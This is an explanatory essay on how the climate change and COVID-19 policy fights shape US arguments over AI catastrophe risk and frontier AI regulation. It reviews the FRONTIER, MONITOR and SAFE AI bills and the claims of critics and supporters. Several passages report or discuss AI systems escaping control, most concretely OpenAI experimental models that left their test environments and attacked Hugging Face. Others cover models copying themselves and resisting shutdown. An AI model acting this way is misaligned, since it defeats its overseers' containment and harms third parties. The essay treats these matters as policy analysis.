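# What the climate change and COVID-19 policy debates can teach about AI risk

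## The AI regulation dispute and why climate change and COVID-19 entered it

Americans debating how to regulate AI often cite the earlier disputes over climate change and COVID-19. Conservative critics of regulation say that warnings about advanced AI repeat an old pattern in which experts predict disaster, governments take new powers, and the disaster turns out smaller than predicted. Some supporters of regulation conclude from the same cases that governments acted too late on sound warnings. Both camps argue by analogy, reasoning that because two cases share some features, what was true of one is probably true of the other.

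The disputed warning is about AI catastrophe risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. People who take this risk seriously are mostly concerned about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. They usually describe two ways a catastrophe could happen. Someone could use a model to make a biological weapon or attack power grids and hospitals. Or a model with goals its developers did not intend could escape their control, and people might then be unable to correct it or shut it down.

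Many of those who expect such an outcome hold senior positions in the field, though critics often call them "doomers", a mostly hostile label. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. They and a third researcher had shared the Turing Award, a computing prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed.

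The people warning about AI were the first to invite the comparison with a pandemic, and they did so while Americans were still arguing over COVID-19 restrictions. Climate change was not in their warning, but it was an obvious next comparison because it is the other recent case in which scientists' forecasts became the grounds for broad economic restrictions and the two parties ended up on opposite sides. By September 2026, President Trump had called the fear of AI a hoax and compared it to the "Global Warming Scam".

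### From the pause letter to the calls for a slowdown

The dispute over remedies began slightly before the statement. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one, and no leading laboratory paused.

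Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing framework, which the Office of Sen. Blumenthal published. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents.

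Congress did not enact it, and states began to write their own laws. That led to a second dispute over federal preemption, in which a national law or order stops US states from enforcing their own rules. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wants federal rules to prevent what he calls a chaotic patchwork of state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a ban of that length "too blunt", Biometric Update reports. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium.

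The Trump administration then acted against state AI laws without Congress. Trump signed an executive order against them in December 2025. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

Preemption has never split neatly along party lines. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a 269-page draft that combined new duties for the largest AI laboratories with a three-year freeze on state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Chip Roy of Texas, whom Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes as a staunch conservative, was among the objectors and called federal preemption a "non-starter".

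Over the summer of 2026 the argument moved from who should write the rules to how fast companies should develop AI. OpenAI disclosed that some of its experimental models had escaped their closed test environments, got onto the internet and jointly attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. On September 12 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI echoed him within two days, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026).

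Outside groups followed on September 16, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined a coalition in writing to Senate leaders that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for the government to set and enforce safety standards and to require independent audits. Its members ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group.

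By then, Congress had many AI bills but had held almost no votes on them. In July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran had introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy planned another "kill switch" bill, and Bernie Sanders, an independent, wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on either proposal or on Hawley's safety bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

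### The three proposals of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI proposals as of early December. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call that a remarkable shift, and it happened quickly. In September, Senate negotiators were still working on a draft that paired the power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

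**The FRONTIER Act**, Trahan's bill, is the least prescriptive. It contains no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check a developer's safety work. The version that she and Obernolte introduced in July, with LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listing three sponsors from each party, shows whom such a law would reach. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

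| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Also publish a safety framework and comply with it, undergo a yearly independent audit, and register with the regulator |
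| Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Also retain a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

The top tier holds roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone develop or release a weapon, committed a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. That threshold is far below extinction, so a legislator who thinks human extinction by AI is a fantasy could still vote for the bill. This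 matters when critics argue as if the whole regulatory agenda depends on the most extreme forecast.

The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or use if the Secretary found such a risk to be imminent. A final order would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Fines for defying the order could reach $10 million per violation per day. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

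**The MONITOR Act**, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service, goes further. It would set up full licensing, requiring developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. Verification organisations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues observe that the act would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Although Trump calls the danger a hoax, his administration already decides when some models come out. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared its GPT-5.6 model for broad release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reads this sequence as the start of government approval for frontier models.

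In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also argues by analogy, but to social media rather than climate change or COVID-19. He argues that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves, that this failed, and that it must not happen again with AI.

**The SAFE AI Act** is the strongest of the three, according to Hashim and colleagues. It is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, released on December 2, Targeted News Service reported. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation,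 a unit of the Commerce Department, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, although the Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says that companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and that the bill brings clear rules, an outside check and room for Utah to set its own safeguards. These reasons depend little on predictions of catastrophe.

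The companies have called for regulation without making clear how much they want. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. All these proposals have little time left, because a new Congress sits in January 2027 and sponsors must reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then.

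### Party cues, partisan gaps and politicised risks

Three terms from political science describe what happened to climate change and COVID-19 and what might happen to AI. The gas stove can illustrate all three.

A risk is politicised when political parties dispute whether it exists, how large it is or what to do about it. Gas stoves, for example, give off nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, and for years this interested mainly specialists in indoor air. In January 2023 a federal product-safety commissioner said that a ban on new gas stoves was possible, and within days Republican politicians were defending the stoves as a matter of freedom. Carbon monoxide from faulty furnaces is deadlier, but it has never become a partisan issue.

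A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders to its supporters about which position is theirs. For example, a Republican cook who has never thought about stove fumes receives a party cue when she hears her Republican governor promise to protect gas cooking.

The partisan gap is the difference between the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer to a survey question. If 60% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said they were worried about stove fumes, the gap would be 35 percentage points.

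AI does not yet fit the pattern neatly. Trump's posts are a clear party cue, but Hawley, Kennedy, Moran and Maloy have given Republicans a different one.

### How to test an argument from analogy

Almost any two policy disputes are alike in some way, so a resemblance proves little. A fair test of a comparison has three steps: naming the feature the two cases share, showing that this feature, rather than something that accompanied it, produced the outcome in the older case, and looking for differences that would change the conclusion.

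One argument against AI regulation is that lockdowns did more harm than good and that regulating AI will therefore do the same. (A lockdown here means legal orders to stay at home or to close businesses and schools, as distinct from advice and voluntary caution.) In both cases, officials restrict an activity because experts forecast mass death. But if the critics are right about lockdowns, the harm came from closing schools and workplaces across whole populations, not from the forecast itself. The conclusion therefore depends on how broad the restrictions are, and the two cases differ a good deal in this respect, since the heaviest duties in the July FRONTIER Act would fall on about five companies.

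The difference in breadth does not fully refute the analogy. If advanced AI would bring new medicines and faster growth, the kind of limit on capabilities that the SAFE AI Act allows could deprive the whole public of some of those benefits, though the loss would be less visible than that from a closed school. The difference also has no bearing on another claim that critics draw from the pandemic, that experts exaggerate.

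The Center for AI Safety compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which could also kill enormous numbers of people. That shared potential supports making AI a global priority only if the chance of an AI catastrophe is more than negligible, which critics deny. The lack of any record of AI catastrophes also weakens the comparison, since researchers can estimate how often pandemics occur from the many that have struck. The comparison therefore conveys how bad the harm would be but gives no evidence of how likely it is.

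Taken apart in this way, the dispute becomes a set of smaller questions, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

- **Decision theory**, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, bears on whether a run of false alarms should lower trust in the next alarm. It also bears on the precautionary principle, the family of rules saying that lack of full proof of harm is not a reason to postpone protection.
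- **Old forecasts**, set against what happened, can show whether climate scientists and epidemiologists did exaggerate. The check is harder than it looks because of the preparedness paradox, the tendency of a successful precaution to make the danger it averted look imaginary.
- **Policy evaluations** can estimate what lockdowns and environmental rules achieved and what they cost. For the pandemic, a common yardstick is excess mortality, deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times.
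- **Historical records** can establish when climate change and COVID-19 became partisan and who made them so.
- **Surveys** can measure the partisan gap on AI today, but they are poor at explaining it.
- **Experiments**, in which researchers show different messages to people at random, can isolate what a party cue or a comparison with climate change does to opinion, at least for as long as the experiment lasts.

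## What critics and their opponents have argued

On September 14, 2026, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, President Trump wrote several posts about AI on Truth Social. He wrote that the people who say AI will destroy the world are "the same people that said, just a short time ago," that climate change would extinguish it. *Trump Calls AI Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax* (Eastman, 2026) quotes that post and his fifth of the day, in which he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that robots would march into American cities. Trump also likened the warnings to a "Global Warming Scam" run by Democrats, according to a BBC report that the climate blogger Peter Sinclair reprinted in *Good News! AI Dangers are a Hoax, Like Climate Change!* (2026).

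A week later Trump called the AI scare "more of a Hoax" than climate change. He wrote that the people who once said "We'll all be dead in twelve years" from global warming were now saying that AI would kill everyone. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) quotes the post and cites NASA to correct its claim that the planet had been cooling. Trump also promised in the post that the Justice Department would "rein things in if we have to", so even he expects that some AI companies may need restraining.

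Trump also gave reasons that did not depend on climate change. According to *"I am the Hoax Buster"*, Basu's (2026) report for Axios, he argued that a slowdown would squander America's lead over China and asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. He never explained why mistakes about the climate, if there were any, should make anyone doubt a warning about AI, though other writers have tried to.

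### The writers behind the comparison

In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Thierer, Weiss-Blatt and Barkley (2024) use "technopanic" to mean alarm about new technology that people stir up by appealing to fear and exaggerating threats beyond what the evidence warrants. They examine who has an incentive to stir up this alarm and how it affects policy, and they blame news coverage for much of it. They grant that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics of AI argue levelheadedly, but complain that scare tactics crowd those critics out. Their thesis is about how people talk, and people can use a frightening tone about real dangers as well as imaginary ones.

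David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcaster who has advised Trump on AI, attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, Basu reports. In the week before Trump's posts, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the coming elections and the growing threat from open-source AI. Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* had already described a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" and put the funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the charitable work that does the most good, at half a billion dollars since 2014. Records of who paid to publicize a warning do not show that the warning is false.

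Watts Up With That?, a blog that has long been a meeting place for climate sceptics, took up AI in September 2026. The guest post *Pumpkin Spice and the AI Apocalypse* (2026) treats an Anthropic researcher's announcement that his product might murder everyone as a seasonal ritual, like foamy lattes. Another, *Much of the AI-will-kill-us-all scare...* (2026), attacks the funding of a push for global AI governance.

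In *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong* (2026), the site's Eric Worrall wrote that nobody needs AI to make a doomsday virus, because in 2001 Australian researchers accidentally found a way to make a relative of smallpox far deadlier and published their method. He also thinks an AI could not copy itself, since anyone who has used a milling machine knows how hard it is to make even simple parts. Neither point is very reassuring. If the recipe is public, the main thing a would-be attacker lacks is skill, which people fear a model could supply. And a model copies itself by copying files, so it needs a computer to run on but doesn't have to make any parts.

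Six testable claims recur in this literature. Few writers make all six, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### Past predictions failed

In *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria*, a Spectator column of May 23, 2026, the British columnist Toby Young wrote that Al Gore had predicted Arctic summer ice would be gone by 2014, and he took this as a sign of how unreliable such soothsayers are. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds more examples, going through nuclear war, toxic pollution, overpopulation and global warming before it gets to AI. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a 1964 magazine article that announced an age of famine and writers of the early 1970s who thought the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, though it now has 8 billion.

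Someone who knows only that a warning is the tenth of its kind, and that the other nine were wrong, can reasonably expect it to be wrong too. But that inference depends on how the nine were chosen, and these writers collect failures and leave out warnings that came true. Some of their entries are also doubtful. CSIS includes a pundit's 2019 statement about how many people the next pandemic would kill, although a pandemic began within months. Palladium includes nuclear war, but eighty years without one do not show that the danger was imaginary, since governments worked to avoid it partly because they feared it. Gore's forecast was one politician's, so it is weak evidence about the record of climate scientists.

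The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* makes a complaint that is harder to answer: nothing could ever prove the warnings wrong. It says alarmists can treat layoffs as confirmation of the danger and, if none come, claim that society acted just in time or that the disaster is merely late. The "just in time" claim is how the preparedness paradox looks to a sceptic. It is sometimes an excuse and sometimes true, and telling which requires estimating what would have happened without the precaution.

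The Dossier newsletter itself checks one prediction, a warning from Senator Bernie Sanders's committee that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. It cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found a labour market that "largely reflects stability", and Anthropic research that found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI. But it is too early for these findings to refute a ten-year forecast, and unemployment figures don't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

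### The same people are warning again

Trump named nobody, but the Dossier first names Bill McKibben, who wrote *The End of Nature*, an early book on global warming, in 1989 and signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in 2023. It also names the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who spent years warning of ecological collapse and now ranks AI alongside climate change and nuclear war. Its institutional example is the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the journal that keeps the Doomsday Clock. In January the *Bulletin* set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, and cited AI as one of the reasons.

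Readers who cannot judge the technical arguments have good reason to look at track records, so the overlap is relevant. But it discredits the AI warning only if these people's climate forecasts failed and the same people make up a large part of those now worried about AI. The second condition isn't met. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio made their names in neural networks, and the executives who called for a slowdown in September run AI companies. Young contradicts Trump here, describing "a new cast of Jeremiahs" who appeared just as the market for climate alarm collapsed and who serve the same educated audience, with its appetite for doom. If the people warning about AI are new, Gore's mistake about sea ice is little evidence of how often Hinton is wrong.

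The test also applies to people who dismiss warnings. If a record of false alarms counts against McKibben, Watts Up With That? should also lose credibility to whatever extent the climate data have contradicted its reassurances. Sinclair's sarcastic headline makes roughly this point. A reader who thinks Trump is wrong to call global warming a scam won't be reassured when he says the same about AI.

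### Fear is a pretext for state power

David Strom, a columnist at the conservative site HotAir, argues that people promote alarm about AI because they stand to gain from it. In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (2026), he calls this "the COVID playbook", in which terrified people agree to things they would normally recoil from. He thinks Democrats want control over what AI presents as reality. Young suspects, more mildly, that educated liberals like these warnings because the remedy is always more committees, institutes and board seats, and so "more jobs for people like them". Testing such claims would require evidence of what these people intended. The claims would also have to explain why Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Celeste Maloy want AI rules.

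Roger Bate writes for the Brownstone Institute, which grew out of opposition to COVID-19 restrictions. In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, he says he used to assume that AI would go the way of railways and bicycles, which also frightened people at first. The pandemic changed his view of institutions rather than of technology. He argues that even without a conspiracy, officials who believe the stakes are existential gain by looking decisive and lose reputation by admitting error. Precaution then "stops being a tool and becomes a doctrine", and emergency powers outlast the emergency. In his account, a private company that makes a mistake faces lawsuits, competitors and angry customers, while a government acting to prevent a catastrophe can call its mistakes necessary, leave others to bear the consequences and keep the details secret. Bate calls the result the oversight paradox: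 anyone who thinks AI must be slowed has to rely on governments and international bodies, the institutions whose recent conduct gives him the least confidence that they would use such power with restraint.

Bate's argument is the most serious of the COVID-19 comparisons because it would hold even if AI were as dangerous as its critics fear. He says it is no argument for complacency, but he wants readers to weigh one danger against another, so he has to show that emergency powers persist. Lockdown orders, the most drastic of them, did end. The July FRONTIER Act seems designed to keep such powers from persisting, since an order suspending a model would lapse after 90 days unless renewed. Bate could answer that officials renew emergency orders easily. His argument is weaker on competition. He reports the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, that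 competition guarantees somebody will cut corners. A few paragraphs later, he lists competition among the forces that keep private companies in check, without explaining why Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong.

In *Frontier Panic*, the geographer Stephanie Wakefield (2026) traces the vocabulary of AI safety back to climate politics. The scientist Johan Rockström proposed planetary boundaries that marked out "a safe operating space for humanity", and he compared humanity to a man standing at the edge of Victoria Falls. AI companies now speak of capability thresholds and guardrails. Wakefield argues that in both cases an authority declares that catastrophe lies beyond some line and secures its own position by keeping people from crossing it.

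This is plausible as intellectual history. But two fields can use the same terms without making the same mistake, and engineers also set thresholds for bridges and boilers. Wakefield says that climate campaigners rehearsed speculative disasters and that Anthropic now does the same with stories of rogue models, but her essay opens with a real event, the attack on Hugging Face.

### Precaution costs more than the harm

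None of these critics has estimated the total harm from restricting AI, but together they identify most of what an estimate would include. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, points to lost growth. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) attributes calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to people across the political spectrum who dislike the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism. Wakefield points to lost experimentation, such as the new forms of art and work that appear only when people can play with a technology before anyone restricts it. Trump cites the race with China. Bate adds that emergency action during the pandemic carried serious risks of its own, which few people understood at the time.

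Michael Lind, a writer outside both parties' mainstreams, prefers using existing law, with modifications, to letting the AI industry regulate itself or writing new, comprehensive rules. *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026), subtitled "Rushed regulation is bad regulation", argues that "there is no 'one' AI". Lind sees the same technology as a different tool in medicine, commerce and national security, and would judge it by its use in each. In support, he cites Trump, who wrote on September 19 that the government could look for "BAD" with the existing criminal and civil justice system, and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and wrote that officials can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products.

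Lind makes Khan sound more like Trump than she is. She ends the passage he quotes by saying that new efforts can and must go on "alongside enforcing existing laws". She was warning against letting new proposals distract from enforcement, not calling them unnecessary.

The larger problem is that existing law mostly applies after harm has occurred. This works when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, because a court can award damages and the company can change the product. Young relies on a similar incentive when he argues that companies will take care of safety without being told to, since a rogue chatbot would destroy their businesses. But a company can't lose more than it has, so the threat of ruin gives it no additional incentive to prevent damage beyond that amount. If the damage is extinction, no court will exist to award damages. The claim that precaution costs too much therefore depends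 on the harm being either very unlikely or repairable.

The pandemic adds a vivid example of a costly precaution. How far that example applies to AI depends on how broad the proposed rule is, and a ban on superintelligence is much broader than a yearly audit.

### The expert consensus was wrong or enforced

Young lists the financial crisis of 2007–08, the rise of radical Islam and the COVID-19 pandemic as threats that the "expert class" managed badly. Bate focuses on how experts reached agreement during the pandemic. He writes that authorities sidelined competing hypotheses and treated dissent "as a moral failing rather than a scientific necessity". He also objects to their reliance on worst-case models.

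The charge that a consensus is wrong and the charge that it is enforced need separate evidence, because either can be true without the other. Enforcement makes agreement weaker evidence for a conclusion. An outsider learns a good deal when a hundred scientists independently reach the same conclusion, but less if half of them kept quiet for fear of their careers, even if the conclusion is correct.

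The comparison with AI is weak on this point because there is no settled consensus on AI catastrophe, as the critics' own essays show. Young notes that plenty of people in the industry think systems built on large language models will never be more than very good at particular tasks. Bate divides those concerned about advanced AI into pessimists, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, and others, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who think careful governance can keep AI under control. Neither group includes people who think the danger is negligible, but they are easy to find and include the president of the United States. Critics can therefore hardly complain of an enforced consensus, and advocates of regulation cannot appeal to expert agreement as climate scientists can.

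### Incumbents want rules that shut out rivals

Young makes the standard objection to red tape, that it favours large companies with compliance departments over "scrappy start-ups". Strom goes further, arguing that the leading AI companies face financial ruin and want regulation to turn them into a cartel that is "too big to fail". That would answer Trump's question about why an executive would ask for rules that hurt his own company, since the rules would hurt his competitors more.

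However, the companies do not behave as a cartel would. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in April 2026 super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums, were attacking safety advocates as "doomers" with backing from Meta and OpenAI, among others. The super PACs accused the advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. The Inquirer found some basis for suspicion in Anthropic's early investors, who included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors. Anthropic answers that good governance means more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself. By the Inquirer's account, OpenAI, which Strom counts as a member of the cartel, was paying to fight the regulation that the cartel supposedly wants.

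How much a rule protects incumbents also depends on how legislators write it. Compliance costs protect incumbents when every company has to pay them, but the tiers in the July FRONTIER Act would spare a start-up most of the burden. A licence that every new entrant needs could protect incumbents, which makes the objection more relevant to the MONITOR Act. Even a rule that helps incumbents may be worth having, as with the safety standards that keep amateurs from building airliners.

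This is also the claim that the climate change debate supports least. Oil companies mostly resisted warnings about their product, whereas several AI companies issue the warnings themselves.

### Oren Cass against hoax and catastrophe

Oren Cass is chief economist of American Compass, a conservative think tank that favors a larger government role in shaping the economy than most Republicans do. His September 2026 essay in *Commonplace* magazine, *How to Worry About AI*, uses the climate comparison more carefully than anything else on the right. It begins, "Catastrophism abhors a vacuum," by which Cass (2026) means that alarm about AI grew louder as alarm about the climate faded.

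He finds the parallels with the climate debate of 2015 "eerie". That year President Obama told Congress that no challenge posed a greater threat to future generations than climate change. François Hollande, then president of France, opened the Paris climate conference by declaring that the future of life was at stake. Pope Francis issued an encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching, and Pope Leo issued one on AI in 2026. Trump is again using the word "hoax", the Chinese government is again the untrustworthy partner, and campaigners are again demanding aggressive regulation and global coordination.

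Cass disagrees with Trump, writing that "neither climate risk nor AI risk is a hoax". He objects that a fight between catastrophism and complacency leaves too little room for the pragmatism with which people usually "muddle through".

His position draws on a decade of work on climate. He wrote about the climate debate for *National Review* in 2013 and about climate "catastrophizing" for *Foreign Affairs* in 2017, and the new essay's title adapts that of an earlier one, "How to Worry About Climate Change". In those pieces he accepted the physical science of rising temperatures but rejected what he calls "poorly constructed causal chains" from a warmer planet to catastrophe. The same distinction is useful for AI, because someone could accept that OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and still ask for evidence at every step between that event and human extinction.

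An example with invented numbers shows the strength and limit of this method. Suppose a route to catastrophe has five steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the ones before it have happened. The chance of all five happening is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, although each step looked likely. A listener absorbed in the story will tend to overestimate the chance of its ending. But there may be other routes, and if three independent routes each have a 17% chance, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Finding the weak link in one scenario, as Worrall tries to do with his virus, does not make the others less likely.

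Muddling through also takes time. People adapt to a changing climate over decades, as they see what a flood or a heatwave does, build differently, and learn from the next one. Cass's optimism applies to AI if its dangers will also arrive gradually and give warnings that people can survive. Those who fear loss of control think developers might not get a second attempt if a system can outwit them. Their central disagreement with Cass is about how fast AI will develop and how visibly it will fail, which the history of climate politics cannot settle.

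Cass himself worries that his "habits of mind" lead him to reject every prediction of cataclysm and to construct elaborate explanations of why things aren't so bad, which "would serve me poorly if cataclysm were indeed imminent". There is some evidence for the worry. In *A useful lesson in AI capabilities, and the misunderstandings thereof*, an earlier comment on an OpenAI model that was good at mathematics and coding, he was unsure whether the model was a bigger advance than the computer or the modern programming language. He added that people who predict a broad replacement of human judgment have "a very good track record" of not understanding what judgment is. So he had already discounted a forecast about AI because of its proponents' track record. In the new essay he at least applies that test to himself, which hardly anyone else in this dispute does.

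One part of his case is weaker than he makes it sound. He considers the lessons of climate worth applying "insofar as a more pragmatic approach to climate change is winning the day". But a political victory does not show that a view is right, because voters may have grown tired of the subject.

### Conservatives who want AI rules

Ten days after Strom's column, *The American Conservative* published *The Left Is Right About AI*, in which Day (2026) argues that America should not let polarization prevent careful thinking about the technology. Earlier that month, in the same magazine, Nicastro's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (2026) had called the need for a political response increasingly urgent. Both wrote after Republicans in Congress had begun to offer their own AI safety bills.

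Some of these writers do not think catastrophe is the main danger. Gregory Conti, in Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, notes that Bernie Sanders and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, both warn that people could lose control of their destiny. Conti is more troubled by the loss of human distinctiveness. He considers machines that converse the greatest social-psychological experiment humans have ever run, and thinks they would do moral and cultural harm even if engineers could guarantee safety, which he doubts they can. None of the six claims applies to this argument. It contains no forecast of disaster, so a history of failed forecasts does not count against it.

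Some of the criticism also comes from resentment of the technology industry. In *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, Ehrett (2026) complains that the big technology companies now steer Trump's coalition and that its social conservatives were "taken for a ride". The Republican columnist Peggy Noonan had already expressed distrust of the industry in 2023, in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*. She wrote it a few days after OpenAI fired and rehired Sam Altman without a clear public explanation, and concluded that the fate of humanity was "in the hands of people not capable of holding it".

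Y2K was the fear that computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because many stored years as two digits. Noonan wants people to focus on AI as if it were Y2K, "only real". Strom also makes the comparison, in a post whose title describes AI doom as Y2K, climate change and COVID "Rolled Up Into One Package". But Y2K is a poor example of a hoax, because programmers spent years repairing code before the date arrived. The lack of major failures is a standard example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful preparation makes the original danger look exaggerated.

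Noonan and Bate share a conservative instinct to distrust powerful people whom nobody can hold to account. Bate distrusts governments, which makes him wary of regulation. Noonan fears the executives and wants the public to pay attention before it is too late. Strom fears both, and after calling the panic a "PsyOp" he lists AI dangers he considers genuine, starting with totalitarian control of information.

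### Climate change and COVID-19 as arguments for regulation

McKibben openly links his two causes. "Given our failure to heed the early warnings about climate change 35 years ago," he said, it would be smart to think AI through. The Dossier quotes this as an admission, along with a similar line from the *Bulletin* about a "collective failure to heed climate warnings". McKibben's whole point is that scientists warned about climate change, governments waited, and the problem became harder to fix.

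McKibben's reasoning has the same flaw as the claim that past predictions failed. Young starts from a forecast that missed and McKibben from one that he thinks came true, but a fair estimate of how often to trust warnings has to include both kinds. McKibben's argument also works only if the grounds for the AI warning are as good as those for the climate warning. Climate scientists in the 1980s could calculate roughly how much heat additional carbon dioxide would trap. Nobody can similarly use a model's abilities to calculate the probability that it will escape control.

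The pandemic can be used in the same way. In *When the Music Stops*, the conservative writer Brad Littlejohn remembers reading on January 23, 2020, that China was about to lock down Wuhan, and realising that this would affect everyone's life. Most Western governments took several more weeks to act. People who use memories like this to argue for AI rules conclude that precautions should come before the danger is obvious. But Littlejohn adds that his dread did not come from the virus being "so dreadfully deadly", and a critic of lockdowns could tell the same story as one about the response to the virus.

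Another argument for regulation is that industries manufacture doubt. Fossil-fuel companies helped persuade the public that climate science was less certain than it was, and technology companies, the argument goes, now have the same motive to make AI warnings look foolish. Worrall's phrase "merchants of doom" inverts the title of *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway of how scientists with industry ties disputed the evidence on tobacco and global warming. The money from Meta and OpenAI behind the attacks on "doomers" is consistent with this argument. But in the AI debate the industry is on both sides, as Anthropic's involvement shows, so anyone who discounts statements that serve a company's interests must also discount some of the warnings.

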